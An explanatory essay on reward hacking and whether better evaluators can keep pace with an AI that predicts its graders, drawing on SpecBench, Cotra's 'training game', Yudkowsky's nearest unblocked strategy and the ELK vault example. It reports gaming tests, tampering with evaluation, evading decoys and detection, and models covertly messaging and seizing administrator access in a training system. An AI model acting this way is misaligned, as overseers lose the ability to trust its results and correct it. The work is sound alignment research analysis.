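# Can better evaluators keep pace with an AI that models its evaluator?

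## Evaluators, optimizers and what keeping pace would mean

Developers improve AI systems by judging what the systems produce. A person compares two answers, a test suite runs a program, or a second AI model grades an essay, and the verdicts determine which behaviour training reinforces. A system can earn a good verdict by doing the task well or by producing output that only looks good, a failure that researchers call reward hacking, specification gaming or reward overoptimization. Developers usually respond by improving the evaluator, with more tests, a more capable grader or more time for the human reader. How long this keeps working depends partly on how the system comes to satisfy its evaluator, and the concern is greatest for a system that can predict what the evaluator will approve.

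An *evaluator* is anything that approves or scores an output: a human rater, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), a judge model, a test suite, or a proof checker. The *optimizer* is whatever pushes outputs towards higher scores, which may be the AI system itself or the training process that shapes it. *Gaming* means getting approval for an output that lacks the quality the designers wanted the evaluator to measure. A *false acceptance* is the evaluator's error in approving such an output. Neither term implies that anyone intended the result.

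### How approval becomes a training signal

Much of the training of current language models runs as a loop. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The loop repeats over thousands of prompts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions serve as the scores. A variant replaces the people with an AI judge. A third method uses automatic checks, such as unit tests or a comparison with a known answer.

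For human feedback, the training process looks for the policy π (the model's rule for producing responses) that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the KL term, weighted by β, penalizes drift away from the starting model π₀. What people actually think of y appears nowhere in the formula. It enters only through r, and r assigns the same number to many different outputs. Wang and colleagues give the case of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that earn equal scores from a flawed evaluator.

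A score can shape a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Besides training, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) considers generating many candidates and keeping the top scorer, and rewriting a model's standing instructions. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised instruction raised the rate at which a judge model approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects, which was its job, did not change.

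An everyday example is a developer who cannot read everything a coding agent writes and runs tests instead, which makes the pass rate the agent's target. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests that the agent could run and hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. When asked to write a C compiler, one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests.

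No such test can be run on a research report. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long, cited reports. A language model drafted a rubric for each question, with a weight on each criterion. A judge model then scored the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the reward was the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. A model can game such a score by copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision but adds nothing to the analysis.

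Copying is easy to recognize, but it is much harder, even for experts, to judge whether a report's experiments support its conclusions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked two researchers to grade AI agents' attempts at the research questions from their own unpublished papers. Both clearly rejected the agents' work, but grading of this depth takes experts days, and the study could cover only two papers. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers along the way. When the reviewers criticized a weak design, the agents mostly added caveats to the text and kept the design. The AI reviewers never accepted the drafts, but a more lenient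 reviewer would have been rewarding careful wording.

### Goodhart's law and three ways to fit an evaluator

The general principle behind these cases is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional form, selecting the highest scores also selects the errors that happened to raise scores most. In the extremal form, extreme scores may lie in a range where the old correlation never held. In the causal form, acting on the measure may break its causal link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example: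 longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length only makes answers longer. In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals may exploit the measure. The amount of harm depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error term. Normally distributed errors give only a very weak form of the law, whereas errors with a heavier power-law tail than the goal make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

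An output can come to fit an evaluator's errors in three ways, and they differ in how much the optimizer has to know.

Selecting outputs by score can exploit a scorer's errors even when the generator knows nothing about the scorer. Wahi works through a toy case with five possible outputs. The rarest, which the generator produces once in 200 drafts, has a true quality of 0.1 but the highest score. Expected quality is 0.31 with a single draft. When the top scorer is kept from a larger batch, expected quality rises to a peak of about 0.68 (by calculation, at eight drafts). It then falls towards 0.1, because the rare bad output turns up in nearly every large batch and is selected. The generator stays the same throughout, and nothing in it refers to the scorer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, as selection gets stronger, true quality may instead rise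 throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. Wahi also points out that a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

Training can leave the same kind of blind fit in a model's weights, as a habit that persists because it scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward.

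Højmark and colleagues use the term *reward-seeking* for a model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Researchers can distinguish this learned representation from a fixed habit by changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards while keeping the task the same. A reward-seeking model will change its behaviour, while a model acting from a fixed habit will not. A model can be reward-seeking without putting its beliefs about the grader into words.

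The most direct route is to predict the evaluator's verdict on each candidate output. For example, an agent whose experiment has failed might consider one paragraph that reports the failure and another that calls the result preliminary. If it expects the grader to mark down the first, it submits the second. From outside this looks like keeping the better of two drafts, but the agent chooses internally, before the evaluator has seen anything. In 2022 Gao and colleagues left active manipulation out of their scaling laws because the models of the time were too weak for it, and they warned that the laws might break down once models became capable of it. Training checkpoints of several frontier models now reason explicitly about what their graders will reward.

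*Modelling the evaluator* means representing what the evaluator will approve and using that representation to choose outputs, so only the learned representation and the explicit prediction qualify. This distinction matters most when the evaluator changes. Suppose developers start counting skipped tests as failures. A habit of skipping tests is no longer rewarded, and a new trick has to be found through trial and error in training. A system that represents its evaluator can apply what it knows about the new rule to outputs that nobody has yet scored. Mallen (2026) similarly argues in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that an AI running on a collection of habits fitted to its training is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, while a competent reward-seeker has a reason to look for them.

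None of this requires ill intent. A procedure that keeps the top scorer has no intentions, and an agent can write code that games a test suite by accident. On SpecBench's database task, agents often wrote a separate routine for each query feature. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its routines could not share information when a query combined features. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to optimizing for one feature test at a time and do not consider it deliberate. A reward-seeking model may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Mallen notes that very different motives can produce identical behaviour in training. Modelling the evaluator can also help with honest work, as when a writer who expects a sceptical reader adds missing evidence.

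### Three standards of keeping pace

An evaluator keeps pace if it continues to meet some standard as the optimizer grows stronger. People who disagree about whether this is possible often have different standards in mind.

The strictest standard for keeping pace is *never being fooled*, which means the evaluator never accepts a bad submission, whatever the optimizer tries. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, considers this unrealistic for ordinary software. It argues that every test or rubric stands in for what the user wanted, and that users often cannot state what they wanted until a bad result shows them what they left out.

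A weaker standard asks only that *gaming pay less than honest work*. Let approval be worth 1, let g be the chance that a gamed output passes and h the chance that an honest attempt passes, and let P be the penalty for a gamed output that the evaluator catches. Leaving differences in effort aside, the standard holds while

g − (1 − g)P < h

Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, so this inequality affects what a system learns. In the Qwen Team's records of one model's coding runs, the model passed the tests in 59.99% of all runs, 41.47% of runs that tampered with the machinery of evaluation, and 72.34% of runs that fetched an existing solution. Tampering seems to have hurt the model's chances of passing and fetching to have helped them, but these are only correlations. If the model tampers mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, the low pass rate reflects the difficulty of the tasks,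 not the quality of the evaluator.

The remaining standard is *bounded errors*, which means that false acceptances occur, but their number and harm stay under a limit the designers can tolerate. Expected harm is the number of outputs, times the share that the evaluator wrongly approves, times the average harm per mistake. That last factor depends on what people do with the verdict. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the model's detected cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success, so accepting those cheats would have inflated the estimate more than twentyfold.

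An evaluator can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a test suite approves 60% of honest programs and 5% of gamed ones, and 100 of a month's 1,000 submissions are gamed. The suite has been fooled, because it approves about five gamed programs. But honest programs are still twelve times as likely to pass, so gaming is less rewarding. The errors are also bounded if developers can undo each gamed program in an afternoon, but not if one of the five erases a customer database, even though the suite is equally accurate in both cases.

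### Fixed, replaced and updated evaluators

A *fixed* evaluator applies the same scoring rule throughout optimization. Developers may instead *replace* it with a better one, which then stays fixed. The Qwen Team did this for web pages. Models had learned to pad their code to get higher scores from a judge that read source code and screenshots. The team replaced it with a judge that scores recordings of the page in use, which removed the benefit of padding.

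A *continually updated* evaluator changes while the optimizer is learning. Shao and colleagues revise their rubrics at each training step, adding criteria against bad habits seen in the latest reports, such as copying. The Qwen Team built a monitor that reads the full record of a coding run and penalizes known shortcuts. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects fresh runs for new shortcuts and adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed the tests while triggering the monitor was 28.57% without monitored training and 0.56% with it.

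The team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models grow more capable. Even if that is right, updating the evaluator might still work, since an update can counter a trick that would have defeated the previous version. But somebody has to notice the trick first. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a model that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots. The monitor's figures cannot rule this out, because they include only the shortcuts the monitor flags and count any trick it misses as clean work. Detecting that kind of failure requires a *held-out evaluator*, one whose verdicts are never used to train or select the system. The hidden tests in SpecBench serve this purpose.

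## The argument that better evaluators only raise the bar

When developers block one trick, a system that can predict its evaluator may find another that the improved evaluator still approves. A pessimistic argument generalizes from this pattern. It concludes that improving the evaluator changes which tricks work but never makes consistent honesty the best way to earn approval. The argument is easiest to assess as a list of premises:

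1. Every evaluator that designers can actually use has some false acceptances.
2. The optimizer can predict some of them.
3. Some of these lie within its reach, meaning that it can find and produce the outputs with the time and computing power it has.
4. Exploiting these errors pays more than honest work on the same tasks.
5. Each improvement removes some exploitable errors and leaves others.
6. Designers eventually run out of better evaluators.

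One reply is that checking an output is easier than producing it. This contradicts premise 1, at least for tasks where a check can catch every bad output, as a proof checker does with formal proofs. Supporters of debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, reject premise 3. Under a sound debate protocol, the judge may still make a mistake, but no strategy can cause one with more than a small probability. Another reply is that the optimizer has too little information about its evaluator, or can compute too little about it, for premises 2 and 3 to hold. Finally, developers may discover later that a system fooled the evaluator. If they then penalize the system, it may no longer benefit from gaming the evaluator, contrary to premise 4. With hindsight, developers may also have a better evaluator than any they had at the time, contrary to premise 6.

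Premise 1 has to be limited to evaluators that approve enough honest work to be useful, because an evaluator that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem to support its pessimism. The theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But an evaluator can still avoid false acceptances by approving only programs that come with a proof it can check, if developers can tolerate its rejecting many good programs.

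Premises 5 and 6 play similar roles in the argument. If premise 5 held for every conceivable evaluator, premise 6 would be redundant. Of the two best-known versions, Ajeya Cotra's relies mainly on premise 6 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's on premise 5.

### Alex and the ladder of graders

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagined a company called Magma that trains a single powerful model, Alex, to do a scientist's work at a computer. Alex first learns to predict and imitate, then goes through reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, with rewards from human judgements and automatic measures. Cotra, an AI safety researcher now at METR, made three simplifying assumptions: Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, this kind of training is enough to produce a model that transforms science, and Magma takes only basic and obvious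 safety measures. Cotra adopted the first and third as a starting point for discussing precautions, without claiming they were true.

Alex's work includes machine-learning research, and much of its reward comes from people, so it learns a lot about how they judge its work. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay marks. Training would push Alex to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers and disregarding their intent whenever that earns more reward.

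One remedy is to hire better graders. In the *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra imagines Alex answering questions from people who believe that the Earth is flat, while people who know that it is round grade the answers for honesty. Alex now loses reward if it tells the flat-earthers what they want to hear. Magma could repeat this many times. Alex would talk to third-graders while sixth-graders judged its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders did, and so on. The hope is that Alex would learn to expect a grader who knows more than its audience, and would always be honest, to be safe.

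Cotra expects better-informed evaluators to stop some kinds of deception. But Magma cannot keep supplying better-informed people forever, and Alex would know that. For any task, the *best available evaluator* is the most informed and thoughtful group the company could plausibly employ. Alex could act as if that group were always watching. It would then be honest wherever the group would catch a lie, but would still repeat the group's mistaken beliefs back to them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Even if only the brightest scholars of the age graded its answers, Alex would probably have received more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun.

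The ladder still helps, since Alex is now honest with the children and the flat-earthers. The errors of the people at the top remain, and the argument does not establish how many there are or how much harm they do. The argument also needs a strong version of premise 2, in which Alex can predict the verdicts of a group that may seldom have graded it, including the group's unnoticed mistakes. This is sometimes easy, as when even the best experts see only a faked camera feed that shows a stolen diamond still in its vault.

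Magma could also require Alex to justify its claims. Cotra concedes that this would likely work well in areas like mathematics and physics, where arguments and demonstrations are unusually easy to produce and decisive. In policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology, people have to weigh evidence that is open to interpretation. They may also be wrong about what makes an argument good. The medieval Church, for example, would have wrongly treated scripture and papal declarations as the final authority. The argument therefore does not apply equally to every task an AI might do.

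### How much gaming has to pay

Cotra argues that better graders would change the training game but would not stop Alex from playing it. Honesty could earn as much reward as playing the training game only if the training data contained no situation in which Alex could realize that dishonesty would earn more. If even a few such situations remained, the best strategy would be to behave well in general and watch for chances to earn more through dishonesty.

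Making gaming a losing strategy on average is not enough against a system that can recognize the tasks where gaming is likely to pass. Suppose approval scores 1, a failed attempt at gaming scores −1, and rejected honest work scores 0. If honest work passes 60% of the time, it averages 0.6 per task. If gaming passes only 5% of the time on average, a system that games every task averages 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. But suppose Alex can recognize 20 tasks in every 1,000 on which gaming passes 95% of the time. Gaming averages 0.9 on those tasks, so if Alex games them and works honestly on the rest, its total rises from 600 to 606.

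However, a lead of 1% may not decide what training produces. Cotra allows that if constant honesty earned almost as much as playing the training game, training might favour honesty because it is simpler, though this is "far from certain". Cotra expects a much larger gap because human graders have large blind spots. The size of the gap therefore matters, and a better evaluator can shrink it even if it never closes it. But training also adjusts behaviour task by task, and the incentive to game is strong on those 20 tasks.

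Magma could also make it harder for Alex to recognize such tasks. It could vary the graders' knowledge and politics, or stage decoys, such as an apparent chance to hack the website where people enter their ratings, and punish Alex for taking them. Cotra concedes that the resulting uncertainty would probably make Alex less likely to attempt fraud, theft or hacking, even in some cases where it could have got away with it. A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let q be the share of apparently safe opportunities that are decoys, let P be the penalty for taking one, and assume that Alex cannot tell decoys from real opportunities. Gaming then earns

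(1 − q) − qP

on average. If honest work earns 0.6 and the penalty is 1, gaming stops paying once q passes 20%. With a penalty of 9, it stops paying at 4%.

Cotra answers that Alex will eventually find opportunities that nobody could have staged. If it finds a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that it is fairly sure no engineer at Magma has, it can assume the flaw is not a decoy. In such cases q is close to zero, and adding decoys elsewhere makes no difference. But Alex needs reliable knowledge of what the engineers don't know.

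*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) gives another reason to doubt decoys. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying are the same signal, and since detection is never perfect, Byrnes expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot leaves the gate open.

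Byrnes applies the same reasoning to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2022 proposal to use reinforcement learning only with a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained." This proposal challenges premise 6 because each new system would face a more capable evaluator. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might keep a comparably powerful system from drifting too far towards deception, but argues that they would still miss some violations. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because a policy of lying increases the system's total reward only if it can find such misses often enough to outweigh the penalties. The evaluator has to prevent systematic exploitation, which is difficult but much easier than catching every violation. Byrnes's claim is also about what the AI would want to do if it were sure of escaping detection, and he leaves open whether it would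 ever have that opportunity.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, described a similar cycle for an AI with an explicit goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, his entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI meant to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish, but as it grows more capable, it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for that, it turns to cocaine. They penalize the known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. After they forbid it to administer any drug by force, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, and finally running an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use.

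In Yudkowsky's notation, the AI's preferences in round i are a utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a value to every outcome. The best outcome it can attain is Xᵢ, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty term Pᵢ to exclude it:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

At first the AI settles on something that seems acceptable, but as its abilities grow, it can consider more options. The best of these under Uᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape the penalty. For example, if heroin has a value of 90 and jokes 10, a penalty of 100 on heroin makes jokes the better choice. But if cocaine has a value of 88, it beats jokes as soon as the AI thinks of it.

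Yudkowsky names three preconditions. First, the AI chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever favoured one option also favours similar options. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the similar options. A designer can check every square in tic-tac-toe and confirm that a ban on the centre leaves no equivalent move, but nobody can check every way of drugging people. Third, the AI has no exact definition of what people value in the domain. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its designers do not need to keep patching it.

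The story applies to evaluators if U stands for the score and each P for a new deduction. The third condition then corresponds to premise 1, since the score does not capture exactly what people want. The other two conditions explain why premise 5 might hold. But in the story, each patch works until the AI's options expand. If the evaluator could improve before each expansion, the cycle would stop, so a ceiling on improvement matters here too.

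Christiano commented below the entry that the concern was basically sensible, but took it as a reason to reject designs in which an AI maximizes some goal, with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions. Such an AI "looks totally doomed", and Christiano thought that reasonable people would mostly explore other designs. Christiano argued that if people cannot define a goal explicitly, they should build a system that does not maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be about whether advanced AI systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", and bet that even the agents Christiano was interested in, which are guided by their overseers' approval, would end up maximizing once somebody worked out the design in detail.

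Current training methods fall between these positions. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards higher values of an explicit score, which is the kind of search Yudkowsky had in mind. But developers often limit that search, for instance with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Christiano's objection is strongest when such limits hold, because the model may never reach the next unblocked strategy.

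### What happens when developers keep patching

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar cycle as an experiment in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of which reconstruct real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies for doing well under the rules, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every successful loophole and added it to the rules. Strategies that violated a patch earned nothing.

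The researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 for five of the reconstructed regulations. Most runs reached their highest scores early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. In the settings on drug patents and credit cards, later strategies used the original exploit, adapted to the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches described how an exploit looked without addressing its mechanism.

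This supports premise 5 for patches of that kind, but is weaker evidence for premise 4. Scores stopped rising, so the later loopholes were not becoming more valuable. The training reward also ranked each strategy against others from the same round, so it kept favouring the best remaining loophole even when that loophole achieved little. The model could read the rules and patches, but could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It therefore found new loopholes without an accurate model of its evaluator, so a version of the argument does not need premise 2. The researchers did not test formal verification of the rules or review by human experts, and they caution that their results do not rule out an effective defence.

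*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a similar case outside simulations, in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. When a crash in July revealed this, OpenAI revoked their access, patched the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. One failed repair does not show that every repair will fail, and Rogero also reports broad agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating.

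The Qwen Team's results with its monitor support the same conclusion. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, as known shortcuts declined, the share of runs that passed without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The better evaluator seems to have moved the model towards honest solutions.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a mathematical reason to expect some failure to remain. They assume that the quality of an output has N dimensions and that the evaluator covers only K of them, with K smaller than N. The AI divides a limited budget of effort among the dimensions. Its effective weight on dimension i is

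λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluator covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not

where wᵢ is how much the designers care about the dimension, rᵢ is how much the evaluator rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluator's signal drives the AI's behaviour. The uncovered dimensions lose the most weight relative to what the designers want. Wang and Huang prove that the AI's allocation must differ from the ideal one and produce a worse result, and that in the standard case the uncovered dimensions get too little effort.

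The proof does not establish how much worse the result is. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, with w and r both equal to 1, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluator covers only the first dimension and λ is 0.5, the AI spends 80% of its effort there, and total quality falls about 5% below the ideal. If λ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.1%. An unavoidable distortion can therefore be too small to matter, and errors may still be bounded even though the theorem rules out perfection.

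Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as AI agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions to check, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A budget of five checks per tool would cover up to 50 of the 55, but at most 500 of the 5,050. This count assumes that each interaction needs its own check, but a test of the finished product can expose faults in many interactions at once.

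### Average errors and errors within reach

All these versions of the argument depend on which errors the optimizer can find, and a small example shows how this differs from the evaluator's error rate. Suppose a task has 1,000,000 possible outputs, and the evaluator wrongly approves 10,000 of them. Developers improve it until it wrongly approves 100, and then until it wrongly approves only 1. One optimizer tries 10,000 different outputs at random, while another searches all 1,000,000. Their chances of finding at least one false acceptance are as follows:

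| False acceptances | Share of all outputs | 10,000 random tries | Complete search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | 100% |

The improvements nearly defeat the blind search but make no difference to the complete one. Garrabrant (2018) illustrates the general point with random numbers in *Optimization Amplifies*. A draw from the standard normal distribution exceeds 4 less than once in 10,000 draws, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds 4.

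An optimizer that models its evaluator can do better than blind search without trying every output. If it can narrow the last error down to 50,000 outputs, it has a 20% chance of finding the error in 10,000 tries. If it can narrow the error down to 10,000 outputs, it always finds it. But if its model of the evaluator is wrong and the error lies outside the outputs it considers, it never finds the error, however many it tries.

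The average error rate, which is the share of false acceptances in a fixed collection of outputs, therefore differs from the errors an optimizer can reach. The pessimistic argument is about the reachable errors, which also depend on how the optimizer searches. An evaluator that makes a hundred times fewer mistakes on a random sample may be no safer against an optimizer that can locate the remaining ones. But proof that a mistake exists does not show that any optimizer can find it. Most real tasks have far too many possible outputs to search completely, so the difficulty of finding an error matters as much as its existence. Even a complete search would find honest outputs that the evaluator approves along with the false acceptance, so something must still lead the optimizer to select the false one.

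## When honest and gamed outputs look the same to the evaluator

An evaluator that can't tell an honest output from a gamed one has to approve both or reject both. Optimizing for its score therefore doesn't favor honesty, and the outcome depends on something else, such as which kind of output is easier to learn or takes less computation to produce. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this situation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. They looked for a way to train an AI system to report what it knows about facts that its trainers cannot check. They considered a series of better evaluators, some with AI assistance, and for each one they could describe a dishonest system that would score as well as an honest one.

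### The vault, the diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate it. An AI runs it instead. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, then carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

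Some sequences trap the robber. Others let the robber leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both end with a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so they get the same rating. But the predictor could hardly foresee what a covered camera will show without somehow representing the cover. The information people need is therefore somewhere inside the predictor.

Developers could extract it by adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train the reporter on questions people have already answered. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training might produce.

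The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and gives an answer such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. When the robber covers the camera with a convincing picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

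### Four rounds of better labels

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution by playing a game with two roles. The *builder* proposes a training method, and the *breaker* describes a possible world in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then show that this world is implausible or propose something else. The breaker's example counts only if the model understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives a plainly wrong answer. To keep the examples precise, the breaker assumes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

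The builder starts with ordinary human labels. A weak AI operates the vault so that people can follow everything that happens, including clumsy attempts at tampering, and label it correctly. The breaker replies that the translator and the simulator give the same answers in all these cases, so they earn the same score. If people ever mislabel a case, the simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistake.

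The builder then finds a human operator who knows more than an observer does. The operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people who watch the video, and labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred discoverable vulnerabilities and the operator exploits one. If each observer thinks of three at random, only 3% will consider the right one. The rest will find no sign of the three they thought of and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates such an observer will usually contradict the operator's label, while the translator will usually agree with it.

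The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. This simulator misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, and in those cases the translator is also wrong, so the labels no longer give the translator an advantage over the simulator. Later, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no person understands. The simulator would check for the hundred known vulnerabilities, find nothing, and report that the diamond is safe.

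People could learn about transistors, so the builder gives them AI assistants that do science and teach them the results. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the assistants are honest. A better-educated operator can now stage and label attacks that nobody could have understood before. However, the predictor gained its knowledge through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, while people learn through experiments and explanations. These two ways of learning may require very different amounts of resources. For example, it may take far more computation to train a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does than to train one that only predicts its shape. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs few resources beyond those used to train the predictor, and these may run out before people have learned everything the predictor knows.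 Training would then fail to eliminate a reporter that simulates the best-informed people those resources can produce, much as Alex could tailor its behavior to the best available evaluator at the top of Cotra's ladder of graders.

In the last round, the builder replaces science with *imitative generalization*, which searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best. In principle, people could then adopt a model as good as the predictor's. But the best model may contain no variable that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. Christiano and colleagues call this difference between the model's concepts and people's an *ontology mismatch*, and compare it to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole universe. People could run the code and predict every frame, but they would still have to find out which parts of it correspond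 to the diamond before they could label anything. The builder is therefore back to the original problem of translating an unfamiliar model into human concepts.

### Modelling the evaluator without intending to deceive

The human simulator models its evaluator without needing goals, an interest in the diamond or a plan to mislead anyone. People produced the training labels by watching videos and drawing conclusions, so a function that reproduces this process fits the labels perfectly. The search procedure doesn't need a plan to mislead anyone either, because a faked video that the reporter approves stays among its candidates.

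This supports premise 2 of the pessimistic argument, that the optimizer can predict some of the evaluator's errors, without assuming a scheming system like Alex. It also gives a reason for premise 5, because after each improvement in the labels, a model could still simulate the improved labeller.

But the breaker's wins don't show how often a training method would fail. The breaker only has to describe one coherent world in which the method fails, however unlikely that world is, so a win shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to work. In the first round, both reporters fit the labels equally well, and nothing in the example determines which one gradient descent would find. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly, since the predictor already understands the situation. ARC's call for proposals,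 *Prizes for ELK proposals*, likewise says that these failures "may or may not come up in practice".

Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because a method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to find another. Their examples are therefore most relevant if the evaluator must never be fooled. No labelling scheme rules out false reports, but they may be rare enough to keep errors bounded if direct translation is usually easier to learn.

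### A penalty on computation time

All four counterexamples leave the two reporters with equal scores, so the builder can try to break the tie by looking at how each one works. Training could minimize

error on the labelled questions + λ × computation time

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, the faster one wins. The translator seems to have an advantage here, because the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is and the translator only has to look it up. The simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the situation to answer a single question.

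The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Suppose that simulating a person takes 1,000 units of computation per question, and that translation takes one unit for every million variables in the predictor. With 100 million variables, translation takes only 100 units, less than simulation, but with 10 trillion, a size that Christiano and colleagues consider, it takes 10 million units, far more than simulation.

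This assumes that simulating a person takes a fixed amount of computation, but some inferences a perfect human reasoner would have to make are extremely hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. If the training questions required such inferences, the simulator would need more computation too, while the translator could reuse work the predictor had already done. But an encrypted message would probably defeat the predictor as well, so the translator would gain no advantage. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer by simulating a person but easy to answer by reading the predictor. Christiano and colleagues could neither construct such a set of questions nor rule it out, and they considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

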